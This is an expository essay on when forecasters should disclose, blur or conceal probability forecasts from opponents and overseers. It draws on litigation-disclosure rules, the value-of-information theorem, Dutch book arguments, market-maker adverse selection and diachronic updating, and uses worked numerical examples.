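# Revealing or Concealing Probability Forecasts When Opponents Can Exploit Them

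## What a forecaster gives away by stating a probability

A probability forecast is a statement of how likely the forecaster thinks an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults. Weather services, banks, intelligence agencies and law firms make them. Forecasters must often decide whom to tell, because a forecast that helps a client or a regulator may also help a rival, an enemy or the other side in a dispute. That risk gives them a motive to withhold the number, make it vague or falsify it. Two fields are relevant to this choice: decision theory, which studies how a single agent should act under uncertainty, and game theory, which studies agents whose results depend on one another's choices.

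### A lawsuit with three parties

Suppose a customer sues a manufacturer for $10 million over a machine that caught fire. The company's directors talk to their lawyers and privately put the chance of losing at 70%. Both the plaintiff and the company's auditor, the outside accountant who checks its published accounts, would like to know that number. The auditor has a right to an honest estimate because investors who rely on the accounts need to know about a loss of that size.

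The 70% is the company's credence, the probability it privately assigns to the proposition "we will lose". The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a credence by the rate at which a person would bet on an event. Philosophers now tend to treat betting as only one aspect of having a credence, as Titelbaum explains in *Precise Credences*, partly because people bet inconsistently over time. An agent that never bets therefore still has credences to hide. An agent that offers odds to anyone also risks a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose whatever happens. A forecast is a probability that the company states to the auditor or anyone else, and it may differ from the credence.

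The plaintiff is an opponent because some or all of its gain from learning the forecast is the company's loss. The auditor is an overseer, a party with a right to judge or correct the forecaster. If only the $10 million were at stake, the lawsuit would be a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. But both sides also pay legal fees, which they would save by settling early, so letting the plaintiff learn some information could leave the company better off.

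Credences also change with new information. Suppose nobody at the company has yet read its engineers' old emails. If the directors find a written warning about the fire risk, they will raise their credence in losing from 70% to 90%; if they find none, they will lower it to 40%. The 70% is their prior, the probability before the new information, and the 90% or 40% is their posterior, the probability after it. A prior must equal the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by its chance of occurring, so the directors must think there is a 60% chance of finding a warning: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.

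### Credence, evidence, rule and action

The company could disclose its credence, the evidence behind it, its updating rule (the plan that sets a new credence for each piece of evidence that might arrive) or the action it intends to take. The plaintiff would use each of these differently, but people don't distinguish them when they talk about "showing one's hand".

A plaintiff who hears only "70%" can use the number without knowing the reasons behind it. If the plaintiff had put its own chance of winning at 50%, it now has reason to raise that estimate, since the manufacturer presumably knows its machine better. It can also guess how much the company would pay to avoid a trial. American companies raised this worry in 2008, when the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, proposed that they publish more about pending lawsuits. *FASB Proposes New Statement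 No. 5*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, warned that a published estimate of exposure could hurt a company in settlement talks if its adversary had underestimated the claim. That estimate was a sum of money, not a probability, but it could inform an adversary in the same way. Plaintiffs' lawyers might also use the figures as evidence in court, according to Accounting Today's *FASB on trial over litigation disclosure*.

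Evidence can affect the verdict as well as the plaintiff's opinion. Suppose the 70% rests on an internal test in which the machine overheated. If the plaintiff obtains the test report, its lawyers can show it to a jury, and the company becomes more likely to lose. The number alone would give them nothing to show. But the report does not reveal the exact credence, because a plaintiff who reads it without the company's other knowledge might arrive at 60% or 95%.

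The updating rule is the least obvious of the four. Suppose a plaintiff knows that a written warning would raise the directors' credence from 70% to 90%, and that a hostile expert witness would hardly change it. The plaintiff then knows to spend its money on document requests rather than experts, and to make its demand just after the warning turns up. Once it has both the rule and the current credence, it can also follow the company's later credences without further disclosure, by watching the same events the company watches.

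Knowing what the company intends to do can make the probability almost irrelevant to the plaintiff. If the plaintiff learns that the directors will settle before they let their chief engineer testify, it need only call the engineer and wait. According to a critique of the FASB proposal in the Corporate Counsel Business Journal, disclosing proposed strategies, key issues and weaknesses would cause this kind of harm by giving the other side a roadmap of the company's litigation plan. The probability alone would not reveal that plan, because directors who see a 70% chance of losing may still go to trial, for instance if they fear that a settlement would bring fifty more customers to court.

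### Ways of not telling

Withholding a forecast means not stating a probability at all. A lawyer who does not answer an auditor may be refusing or may have no view, so the auditor has to interpret the silence carefully. *AS 2505 ARM Amendment*, guidance from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed US companies, distinguishes refusing to respond from being unable to form a conclusion on a matter of judgment.

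A vague forecast, such as "likely" or "between 50% and 90%", is true but covers many credences. American practice relies heavily on such words. PCAOB's *AS 2505* sets out how an auditor should ask a client's lawyer about litigation, but the lawyers answer under a policy of the American Bar Association. *The ABA Statement on Audit Responses* (2020) says that this policy lets them assess the likely outcome only when a loss is "probable" or "remote". Accounting rules treat a loss as probable if it is likely to occur and as remote if the chance is slight. The wide category between them is "reasonably possible", which Mondaq's *FASB Proposes Changes to Loss Contingencies Disclosure Requirements* explains as more than remote but less than likely. None of these accounting definitions contains a percentage. Lawyers who think that 70% falls short of "probable" will give the auditor no assessment,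 and lawyers who think that it qualifies will use the same word they would use for 95%. So the overseer in the lawsuit, despite its entitlement, may never see a forecast as precise as the directors' own number.

A misleading statement, unlike a merely vague one, is meant to create a false belief. The company misleads the plaintiff if it truthfully says "we have won our last four cases of this kind", knowing that those cases involved a different machine. It lies if it states 30% when its credence is 70%. These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a chief executive who speaks of "strong defences" may be either vague or misleading. The distinctions still matter to the auditor, who can ask follow-up questions about a vague or selective answer but can do much less with a false one.

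A single verdict will not expose the lie, since a company that states a 30% chance of losing and then loses may just have been unlucky, but a long record might. A forecaster is calibrated if events it forecasts at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. If a company said 30% before a hundred trials and lost seventy of them, its forecasts were poorly calibrated, which is reason to suspect it of lying. But a company can be calibrated and still conceal what it knows about individual cases. If it loses 40% of all its lawsuits and states 40% before every one, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated but reveal nothing about which cases it expects to lose.

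### Why the problem does not arise for one person alone

If nobody who hears the 70% can affect the directors' results, the directors lose nothing by stating it. Gaining information doesn't harm a decision-maker without opponents either. The statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 note that an agent never lowers its expected utility (the average value of the results, weighted by their probabilities) by making a free observation before choosing.

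Suppose the directors in the example of the unread emails must decide whether to keep $10 million in cash in case they lose the suit. Holding cash costs them $1 million in forgone earnings whether they win or lose. Investing the money costs nothing if they win and $2 million in emergency borrowing if they lose. At a 70% credence that they will lose, investing has an expected cost of $1.4 million, so they hold cash. Now suppose they can first read the emails at no cost, with a 60% chance of finding the warning. If they find it, their credence rises to 90%, investing has an expected cost of $1.8 million, and they still hold cash. If they do not, their credence falls to 40%, investing has an expected cost of $0.8 million, and they invest. Their expected cost before reading the emails is therefore 0.6 × $1 million + 0.4 × $0.8 million, or $920,000, which is $80,000 less than the cost of deciding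 without reading them.

Good's proof generalises this. Write f(j, k) for what act j contributes to expected utility in the case where the observation gives result k, weighted by the probability of that case. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

On the left the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right it must pick one act to cover them all. The left side is therefore never smaller, and the two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of Good's answer to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

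The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and revises its credences by conditionalisation, which sets the new credence in A, after learning E, to the old credence in A given E. It also assumes that making the observation does not itself reduce the agent's utility and does not affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends. This last condition is easy to accept when the event is rain, but it fails when the event is another person's decision and that person knows, or suspects, that the agent has made the observation.

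Suppose the plaintiff can send one final demand that it cannot withdraw. If the plaintiff knows that the directors will read the letter before they act, it can ask for slightly less than a trial would cost them, and they will pay. If it knows that they have already fixed their own last offer and cannot receive letters, the demand is useless. The company therefore does better when the plaintiff knows that the directors cannot be reached. Bertschinger, Wolpert, Olbrich and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe the same effect in games with a first-mover advantage, where seeing the first player's move hurts the second player.

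Reading the emails can backfire on the directors in a similar way. While the plaintiff knows that they haven't read the emails, it can infer little about the contents from a generous offer. Once it knows that they have read everything, the same offer suggests that they found the warning, and the plaintiff holds out for more.

In both stories the damage comes from what the plaintiff knows about the company's knowledge. The usual examples of harmful information compare equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) of two different games. In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) argues that the comparison should be made within one larger game of incomplete information, and shows that if only one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off at equilibrium. On the natural reading of this result, directors who read the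 emails in real secrecy are no worse off for having done so.

Forecasts are hard to keep secret because the directors will presumably act on what they read, and opponents can learn from those actions. *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) models players who each receive a private, noisy signal of a shared quantity while trying to push it in the direction they prefer. Each push also changes what opponents infer, and the effect of this change on the player's payoff can be calculated. That effect disappears only if the player's actions cannot influence the signals opponents receive, as is the case for someone forecasting rain.

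### Morgenstern, Holmes and Moriarty

In his 1928 habilitation thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his reasoning that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that altered the outcome being forecast. Morgenstern thought this set social events apart from natural ones. Others replied in 1954 that some published forecasts can still come true after everyone has reacted to them, but they considered a public that responds to the forecast, not an adversary trying to defeat it.

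Morgenstern's thesis also considered the adversary, using a chase from the Sherlock Holmes stories in which Holmes is on a train to Dover with his enemy Professor Moriarty behind him. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an intermediate station. But Moriarty can work that out, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on to Dover, and the reasoning never ends.

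In the simplest version, Holmes escapes if the two men get off at different stations, and Moriarty catches him if they get off at the same one. If either man can predict the other, he wins every time. If each tosses a fair coin, Holmes escapes half the time, and neither can do better while the other keeps tossing. Holmes therefore has to hide where he will get off, and stating a probability for Moriarty's choice would reveal this just as surely as stating his own plan. If he announced an 80% chance that Moriarty would go to Dover, Moriarty would infer that Holmes planned to get off early and would do the same, making the forecast wrong.

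Seven years later Morgenstern criticized the assumption of perfect foresight in general equilibrium theory, which is economists' account of how all markets balance at once. In passages that *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) quotes in English, he wrote that, taken literally, it was "a completely nonsensical assumption" that would require a population of identical demigods, each of whom had mastered economic theory. The train chase shows one problem with the assumption, since two such demigods could not both foresee how the chase ends. Whichever of them foresaw losing would get off somewhere else.

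Publishing a forecast can also change the probability being forecast in the lawsuit, though the effect is milder. If the company publishes its 70% chance of losing, the plaintiff may hire better lawyers and refuse to settle, which may raise that chance to 80%. FASB's 2008 draft allowed for this. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *FASB Proposes Expanded Disclosure Standard for Loss Contingencies*, a company could leave out information if disclosing it might affect "the outcome of the contingency itself" to the company's detriment.

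## How opponents profit from posted odds

A company that gives a plaintiff a forecast of 70% reveals information but does not commit to anything. An agent that posts odds commits to accepting bets from anyone at the prices it names. Opponents can then take its money directly, without waiting for a trial or a negotiation. An opponent can do this by arithmetic alone if the odds are inconsistent with one another. Otherwise, it has to know more about the event than the agent does.

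### Odds that do not add up

Suppose an agent sets a price of $0.60 on a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and $0.50 on a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry, and will buy or sell either one. An opponent sells the agent one of each. The agent has paid $1.10 for two tickets, and exactly one will pay out, so it loses $0.10 whether or not it rains. Each purchase looks fair to the agent because the price is exactly what its odds imply the ticket is worth. If the prices had been $0.40 and $0.50, the opponent would have bought both tickets for $0.90 and collected $1. The opponent needs no opinion about rain in either case, and with a thousand pairs of tickets it makes $100.

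This is the simplest Dutch book. An agent's betting quotients are the prices it sets on tickets that pay $1. The general theorem, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, is that if these quotients break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a net loss. The axioms are that no probability is negative, a statement true by logic alone has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

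The proof shows how an opponent can profit when an agent violates each axiom. An agent that prices a ticket below zero is offering to pay someone to take it, and may then owe that person $1 as well. If the agent prices a logical truth at $0.90, the opponent buys the ticket and is certain to collect $1. If it prices a home win at $0.30, a draw at $0.20, and "a home win or a draw" at $0.40, the opponent sells it the two separate tickets for a total of $0.50 and buys the combined ticket for $0.40. The payouts cancel whatever the result, so the opponent keeps $0.10.

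Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse theorem in 1955. If an agent's betting quotients are coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss to either side. Their proofs restrict the betting, for instance to a finite number of bets, and Dutch books that use bets at two different times raise separate questions about how the agent revises its credences. Within those limits, an agent that fears a Dutch book can correct its odds instead of hiding them, which only requires working out how its propositions are logically related.

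### Coherent odds against someone who knows more

Coherence rules out a certain loss, but an agent with coherent odds can still lose money on average. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, studied a stock exchange dealer who quotes an "ask" price for selling a share and a lower "bid" price for buying one. Economists had usually attributed the gap between these prices, called the bid–ask spread, to the dealer's costs of holding inventory. Glosten and Milgrom gave their dealer no costs and assumed enough competition to hold expected profit at zero. The dealer still needed a spread because of adverse selection, which means that the customers who accept a price include those who know it is wrong. These customers may be insiders, or they may simply be better at interpreting public information.

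Suppose an agent's credence in rain is 0.5, and it offers to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price of $0.50. One bettor in five already knows whether it will rain, and the rest buy or sell at random. The agent breaks even on average with the random bettors. An informed bettor buys when rain is coming, sells when it is not, and gains $0.50 either way. The agent therefore loses an average of 0.2 × $0.50, or $0.10, per bet, even though its odds are coherent and its forecasts may be perfectly calibrated.

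The price A at which it breaks even with buyers satisfies

0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − A) = 0.8 × 0.5 × (A − 0.5).

The left side is the expected loss to informed buyers. An informed bettor arrives with probability 0.2 and buys only if rain is coming, which has probability 0.5. The agent then loses 1 − A. The right side is the expected gain from random buyers, who arrive with probability 0.8, buy half the time and overpay by A − 0.5. The solution is A = 0.6, and the matching equation for sellers gives a buying price of 0.4. At these prices an informed bettor still makes $0.40 on each ticket, but the random bettors' losses now cover that profit.

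These prices are also posteriors. If rain is coming, 60% of bettors will want to buy (all of the informed ones and half of the others), and if it is not, only 40% will. An agent with a prior of 0.5 that meets a buyer should therefore raise its credence in rain to 0.6, the price it has just charged. Glosten and Milgrom describe this as a price the dealer will not regret after the trade. The agent bases its next quotes on the new credence, so after one purchase they rise to $0.50 and about $0.69. After enough bets, the agent's credence approaches that of the informed bettors, and the spread shrinks towards zero.

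### Spreads, stake limits and refusals to quote

An agent with a credence of 0.5 that buys at 0.4 and sells at 0.6 is refusing to trade at its credence. An opponent who knows that the agent prices to break even can still calculate the credence from the two prices. An agent without competitors can also hide the credence itself. If it buys at 0.30 and sells at 0.65, others learn only that its credence probably lies somewhere between.

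A wider spread also reduces the loss on each bet with an informed customer. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early statement of this idea, including the point that the market maker earns more from customers who trade because they need cash. That is true only while those customers keep trading. The spread needed to break even depends on who is betting. When the credence is 0.5, it equals the share of informed bettors, so if half of all bettors knew the outcome, the quotes would have to be 0.25 and 0.75.

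Stake limits address a problem that Glosten and Milgrom set aside by letting each customer trade only one unit at a time. Suppose the informed bettors want a hundred tickets each and the random bettors want one. If the agent must offer the same price for orders of every size, its break-even quotes become about 0.02 and 0.98, which are nearly useless as forecasts. A limit of one ticket per bettor brings them back to 0.4 and 0.6, so the agent can publish more informative odds. The agent could also charge more for large orders, since a large order is a sign that the customer may know something. Trade size moves the price for this reason in the model in *Price Trade Size and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987).

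Sometimes the agent expects to lose money at any price. Suppose the random bettors will not pay more than $0.55 for the rain ticket. At $0.55, the agent expects to gain $0.02 from random bettors and lose $0.045 to informed ones for each bettor who arrives. At any higher price, only informed bettors buy. The agent should then refuse to sell tickets, as the dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model does when there are too many informed traders or their information is too good. Glosten and Milgrom point out that this refusal also hurts others, because trading would have brought the private information into the price. A market that closes for this reason stays closed until the information gets out some other way.

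The manufacturer in the lawsuit is in about the worst position to post odds. Hardly anyone would want to bet with its directors on their own case except people with inside knowledge, such as the plaintiff or a former engineer. The directors should not post odds, because they would have no uninformed bettors to cover their losses to these insiders.

### Does anyone have to post odds?

Dealers choose to quote prices, but most people and companies with credences never do. This matters for a well-known philosophical argument that uses the Dutch book theorem to conclude that rational credences must obey the probability axioms. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1988), in *Against Conditionalization*, think the argument needs several premises its defenders rarely state.

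The Dutch book argument assumes that somebody compels the agent to post odds. Without compulsion, the agent can use deductive logic alone to refuse any set of bets that is sure to lose, whatever its credences. Even an agent that neither enjoys nor dislikes gambling has a reason not to bet at odds equal to its credences, because its stake is tied up until the bet is settled. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains on a day one year from now, another pays $1 if it doesn't, and money earns 5% in the meantime. The agent should pay only about $0.95 for the pair, which will certainly return $1. Its buying prices then add up to less than $1, though it has made no mistake about probability.

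The opponent can profit this way only if the agent also has to accept every bet at its posted odds. If the agent could refuse bets, it might buy the rain ticket for $0.60 and then turn down the dry ticket after noticing that buying both would lose money.

Finally, an agent with incoherent odds loses money only if someone exploits them. Bacchus and his co-authors suggest, as a very pessimistic guess, that an agent open to a Dutch book might meet one in one case out of ten. If a Dutch book would cost the agent $50, and checking all its odds for coherence would cost $20, then on that guess it does better to skip the check and accept an expected loss of $5. They call it "paranoia, not rationality" to insist on removing the mere possibility of loss.

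An incoherent agent is sure to lose only if it cannot refuse the bets and the opponent is trying to maximise its own profit and makes no mistakes. If a bookmaker took the opposite side of every bet in a Dutch book, the agent would be sure to gain, even if it were forced to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls such a set of bets a "Czech book".

If all these premises hold, Bacchus and colleagues argue, the agent has reason to post coherent odds but no reason to make them match its credences. They imagine an agent who thinks a coin has a 0.4 chance of landing heads but offers even money on both sides. The posted quotients are 0.5 and 0.5, so nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent, but it may still expect to lose money, depending on which side people bet on. A bettor who backs tails pays $0.50 for a ticket that the agent thinks is worth $0.60, so the agent expects to lose $0.10. If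 the bettor backs heads, the agent expects to gain $0.10.

An agent can thus post false odds to hide its credence without risking a sure loss, but it will lose money on average if its opponents share its view of the coin or know more about it. If the rules allow separate buying and selling prices, the agent can hide its credence more cheaply. For example, it could buy heads tickets at $0.35 and sell them at $0.55. Those prices do not reveal that its credence in heads is 0.4, and it expects to gain on any bet with someone who knows no more about the coin than it does.

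### A fault in the credences themselves

Many defenders of the Dutch book argument agree that clever bookmakers are rare, but say that the argument reveals an inconsistency whether or not anyone loses money. Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in 1926, wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on the exact form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". The agent in the rain example would pay $1.10 for the two tickets, which together are certain to pay exactly a dollar, but presumably would not pay $1.10 for a dollar bill. Brian Skyrms likewise treats the laws of probability as conditions for giving a bet the same value however it is described. Brad Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind" inconsistency, because the agent gives one option two different values.

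All three put the fault in how the agent values bets. Christensen, in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), puts it in the beliefs themselves. He argues that someone with no preferences at all who thought rain more likely than "rain or snow" would still be making a mistake, and that it would be odd to call it a mistake about preferences. In his version, a credence of 2/3 "sanctions" odds of 2 to 1 as fair, other things being equal, even if the person has a good reason not to bet, such as a dislike of risk. If someone can work out how to inflict a sure loss at a set of odds without knowing any facts about the world, something is wrong with those odds, and with any set of beliefs that sanctions all of them. Christensen offers this as intuitive support for the probability axioms, not as a conclusive proof.

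The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several objections. Armendt's diagnosis does not fit every case. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof may be less than certain of it, which breaks the axioms, without valuing any option in two ways. Bets that are fair separately also may not be fair as a package. A man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to make both. Christensen later met this objection by considering only "simple agents", who value nothing but money and value every dollar equally. But then the fault may lie in the combination of their credences with those preferences, so it does not follow that the same credences are defective in people with other preferences.

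The entry credits a further objection to Brian Hedden. The argument relies on the rule that a bet is fair when its expected value is zero, but applying this rule in the usual way assumes that an agent's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, which is much of what the argument was supposed to prove. The entry concludes that incoherent credences do involve a defect in valuation if credences guide the valuation of bets in the idealised way the argument assumes. It finds no proof that merely having incoherent credences is irrational.

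If Bacchus and his co-authors are right, an incoherent agent can solve the whole problem by keeping its odds secret or refusing to bet. On Ramsey's or Christensen's view, secrecy protects the agent's money from opponents, but its incoherence is still a fault.

Incoherent credences can lose money even when nobody is exploiting them. Suppose the organisers of a festival privately hold credences of 0.60 in rain and 0.50 in dry weather. One department pays $60,000 for a contract that pays $100,000 if it rains, and another pays $50,000 for a contract that pays $100,000 if it stays dry. Neither seller knows the organisers' credences or has heard of the other sale, but the organisers still spend $110,000 to receive $100,000. This supports the milder claim that incoherent credences are a bad guide to action, though not Christensen's stronger claim about the beliefs alone. It gives the organisers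 a reason to correct their credences, which they can do in private, but no reason to post odds, since even coherent odds would lose money to anyone with a better weather forecast.

### Interval credences

An agent may also decline to name a single price because it has no single credence. Bacchus and his co-authors think that intervals may describe belief better than exact numbers do, and that it is easier to find odds a person would refuse than odds at which they would take either side. Suppose an agent's credence in rain is the interval from 0.10 to 0.80. It will buy the $1 rain ticket for less than $0.10 and sell it for more than $0.80, and at prices in between it may do neither. Opponents see only the wide spread, so they cannot tell whether the agent is undecided or is protecting an exact credence.

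Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent never has interval credences. He imagines an agent who knows in advance that it will be offered two bets in immediate succession, and that its opinion about rain will not change in between. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not, while Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. Bet A amounts to selling a $25 rain ticket at a quotient of 0.6, and Bet B to buying one at 0.4. An agent with an exact credence accepts A if the credence is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. If the agent instead has an interval from 0.10 to 0.80, each bet seems optional, and it may refuse both and give up a sure $5.

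Elga considers rules that would prevent the agent from refusing both bets and finds fault with all of them. For example, one rule has the agent bet as if its credence were 0.45, the midpoint of its interval. The agent would then value a $100 rain ticket at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as an exact credence. Another rule has the agent narrow its interval after refusing Bet A so that it would accept Bet B, which means changing its opinion about the weather without new evidence.

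In reply, Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through one such answer, in which the agent looks ahead to its second choice and follows maximin, a rule that picks the act with the highest minimum expected value across the interval. Once it has accepted A, accepting B guarantees $5, while refusing B could have an expected value as low as −$5, so it will accept. Once it has refused A, accepting B could have an expected value as low as −$7.50, so it will refuse. The agent can foresee this when it decides about A, so it accepts both bets. Mahtani rejects this answer, arguing that agents with imprecise credences bet in unstable and unpredictable ways,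 which makes it hard for the agent to count on its own next choice.

Elga's example is a weak objection to using intervals against opponents, because no opponent would offer a pair of bets that gives away $5. The agent would miss that profit only with people who were not trying to beat it, such as two customers who wanted to insure against different weather and would both be put off by such a wide spread.

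## Revising a forecast without announcing how

In the Dutch books described so far, the agent's credences do not change between bets. But forecasters revise their odds when news arrives. An opponent who knows beforehand how they will revise them may be able to profit, even if the odds are coherent both before and after the revision. Philosophers call a set of bets that exploits such a revision a diachronic Dutch book, meaning one that runs across time. David Lewis proved the theorem behind it in a handout for a Princeton seminar in 1972, as Richard Pettigrew recounts in *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization*. Paul Teller published the proof the next year and credited Lewis.

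### Betting before and after a semi-final

The philosopher Joel Velasco's *Handout for Phil 4300* has an example from American football. Before the Minnesota Vikings play a semi-final, an agent posts odds of 0.5 that they will win it and 0.3 that they will win the final. They cannot win the final without winning the semi-final, so the agent's credence that they win the final, given that they win the semi-final, is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. An agent that conditionalises would therefore post 0.6 after a semi-final win, but this one announces that it will post 0.5.

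Before the semi-final, an opponent sells the agent a conditional ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the Vikings win the final and refunds the $0.60 if they lose the semi-final. The opponent also sells the agent a side ticket for $0.05 that pays $0.10 if the Vikings win the semi-final. If they do win it, the opponent buys a $1 ticket on the final from the agent at the new price of $0.50. Each bet is fair by the agent's odds at the time.

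If the Vikings lose the semi-final, the agent gets its $0.60 back but has wasted $0.05 on the side ticket. If they win, the two tickets on the final cancel out, and the agent has lost $0.10 by buying at $0.60 and selling at $0.50. The side ticket makes it a profit of $0.05, so it is again $0.05 down, whoever wins the final. (The handout uses a smaller side ticket, which makes the losses $0.03 and $0.07.)

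Instead of a conditional ticket, the opponent can sell the agent two tickets for $0.30 each. One is an ordinary ticket on the final, and the other pays $0.60 if the Vikings lose the semi-final. Together they cost and pay the same as the conditional ticket.

To generalise, let E be the news and A the event that the forecast is about. Let x be the agent's old credence in A given E, and let x − y be the credence it has announced for the time after E. The opponent sells it the conditional ticket for x, and a side ticket that pays y if E happens, for which the fair price is y·P(E). If E does not happen, the agent loses the price of the side ticket. If E happens, its total is

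−x + (x − y) + y − y·P(E) = −y·P(E).

The agent loses y·P(E) either way, which for the Vikings is 0.1 × 0.5, or $0.05. If it had announced 0.7 instead of 0.5, the opponent would have made the same profit by taking the other side of all three bets. When the deviation is small and the news unlikely, the agent loses little per ticket (0.01 × 0.1, or $0.001), but without a stake limit the opponent can trade thousands of tickets.

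### Agents that escape

This works only if the opponent knows, before the semi-final, whether the new credence will be above or below 0.6. If the opponent sold the conditional ticket at $0.60 and the agent then posted 0.7, the opponent would have to pay more than $0.60 to buy the ticket back. Howson (1993), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, credits Ian Hacking with first pointing out, in 1967, that an agent does not expose itself to a Dutch book just by failing to conditionalise, as long as its new credences are coherent. Lewis's theorem applies only when the agent has settled on an updating rule in advance and the opponent knows the rule.

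Velasco's handout lists four bookmakers against whom nobody can make a Dutch book. One conditionalises. Another follows a different rule but does not announce it. A third announces a rule but may not follow it. The last has no rule and might set its odds each morning by rolling dice.

The bookmaker that conditionalises can publish its rule, because y is then zero. Knowing the rule may still help an opponent in other ways, as it helped the plaintiff who learned to spend money on document requests. The agent must also be careful about what it counts as evidence. Suppose the manufacturer's directors know that one of three engineers, Ahmed, Brook or Chen, wrote the warning about the fire risk, and think each equally likely. Their lawyer, who knows the answer, offers to name either Brook or Chen as someone who did not write it. Whichever name the directors hear, if they conditionalise only on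 that engineer not having written the warning, their credence in Ahmed rises from 1/3 to 1/2. An opponent can therefore buy a $1 ticket on Ahmed from them for $0.33 beforehand and sell it back for $0.50 afterwards.

The directors went wrong by ignoring how the lawyer chose the name. If they conditionalised on "the lawyer named Brook", and thought the lawyer would choose at random when both names were available, their credence in Ahmed would stay at 1/3. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, shows that Lewis's theorem requires that no two of the things an agent might learn can both be true. "Brook did not write it" and "Chen did not write it" can both be true, and when possible evidence overlaps like this, conditionalisers are open to Dutch books themselves. Gallow argues that some agents really do face such situations, so the first bookmaker on the list is safe only if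 its possible pieces of evidence do not overlap.

### What secrecy is worth

A bookmaker with a private rule avoids a certain loss but may still lose on average, because an opponent can guess. Suppose 0.5 is the correct probability of a semi-final win, and the agent's new credence will miss 0.6 by 0.1 in one direction or the other. The opponent guesses the direction, is right with probability q, places the same bets as before and closes them out after the semi-final. The side ticket is fair, so it adds nothing on average. The other two bets gain y if the guess was right and E happens, and lose y if the guess was wrong and E happens. The opponent's expected profit is therefore

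(2q − 1)·y·P(E).

The opponent's expected profit is the full $0.05 when it is sure of the rule, and zero when its guess is no better than a coin toss. At q = 0.7 the expected profit is $0.02, but the opponent now has a 15% chance of losing $0.15, which happens if it guesses wrong and the Vikings win the semi-final. Otherwise it makes $0.05. An opponent that can bet only once might be put off by that risk, but one that could repeat the bets on a hundred unrelated games would expect to make $2 and would almost certainly make a profit.

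The agent's past revisions help the opponent guess which way it will err next. Anyone who saw the old odds on both games and the new odds on the final can work out whether the agent fell short of its conditional credence or overshot it. If the opponent knows that the agent always errs in the same direction, a single revision will reveal which direction. If the opponent instead thinks the agent either falls short seven times in ten or overshoots seven times in ten, and considers the two equally likely at first, it should put the chance of another shortfall at 58% after seeing one and at about 64% after seeing two in a row. That chance can't go above 70%, so the expected profit on these bets can't go above $0.02. The agent could slow the opponent's learning by not posting odds on the semi-final, since the opponent can't calculate 0.6 from 0.3 alone, but it would then have fewer bets to offer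 its honest customers.

An agent that sets its revised odds by rolling a die can still lose money on average. Suppose that after a semi-final win it rolls a die and posts the number divided by seven as its odds, which range from about 0.14 to 0.86 and average 0.5. An opponent who knows about the die can sell the conditional ticket for $0.60 and buy it back for $0.50 on average. The opponent expects to make $0.05, the same as under the announced rule, although it will lose money if the Vikings win the semi-final and the agent rolls a five or a six. The agent avoids an expected loss only if its random odds average 0.6.

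A bookmaker that advertises a rule and then breaks it can make a profit. If it announces 0.5, lets the opponent place the first two bets and then posts 0.7, it gains $0.15 when the Vikings win the semi-final and loses $0.05 when they do not, provided the opponent closes out its position at the new price. This works only while opponents believe the announcement, and they will stop believing it once the bookmaker has broken its rule a few times. A forecaster with a legal or professional duty to explain its revisions may not be allowed to do this.

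### Does a sure loss reveal a fault?

Suppose two agents follow the same updating rule, but only one has made it public. They differ only in what their opponents know, so if the rule is irrational for the agent who announced it, it is also irrational for the one who did not. Philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational for either.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) summarises David Christensen's 1991 argument that someone who has one credence today and a different one tomorrow is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. If one colleague prices a rain ticket at $0.60 and another prices it at $0.50, an opponent can buy from the second, sell to the first and keep $0.10, even if neither colleague has made a mistake. Howson agrees. An agent that takes the early bets while planning not to conditionalise is foolish with its money, but it never regards two different prices for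 the same ticket as fair at the same time.

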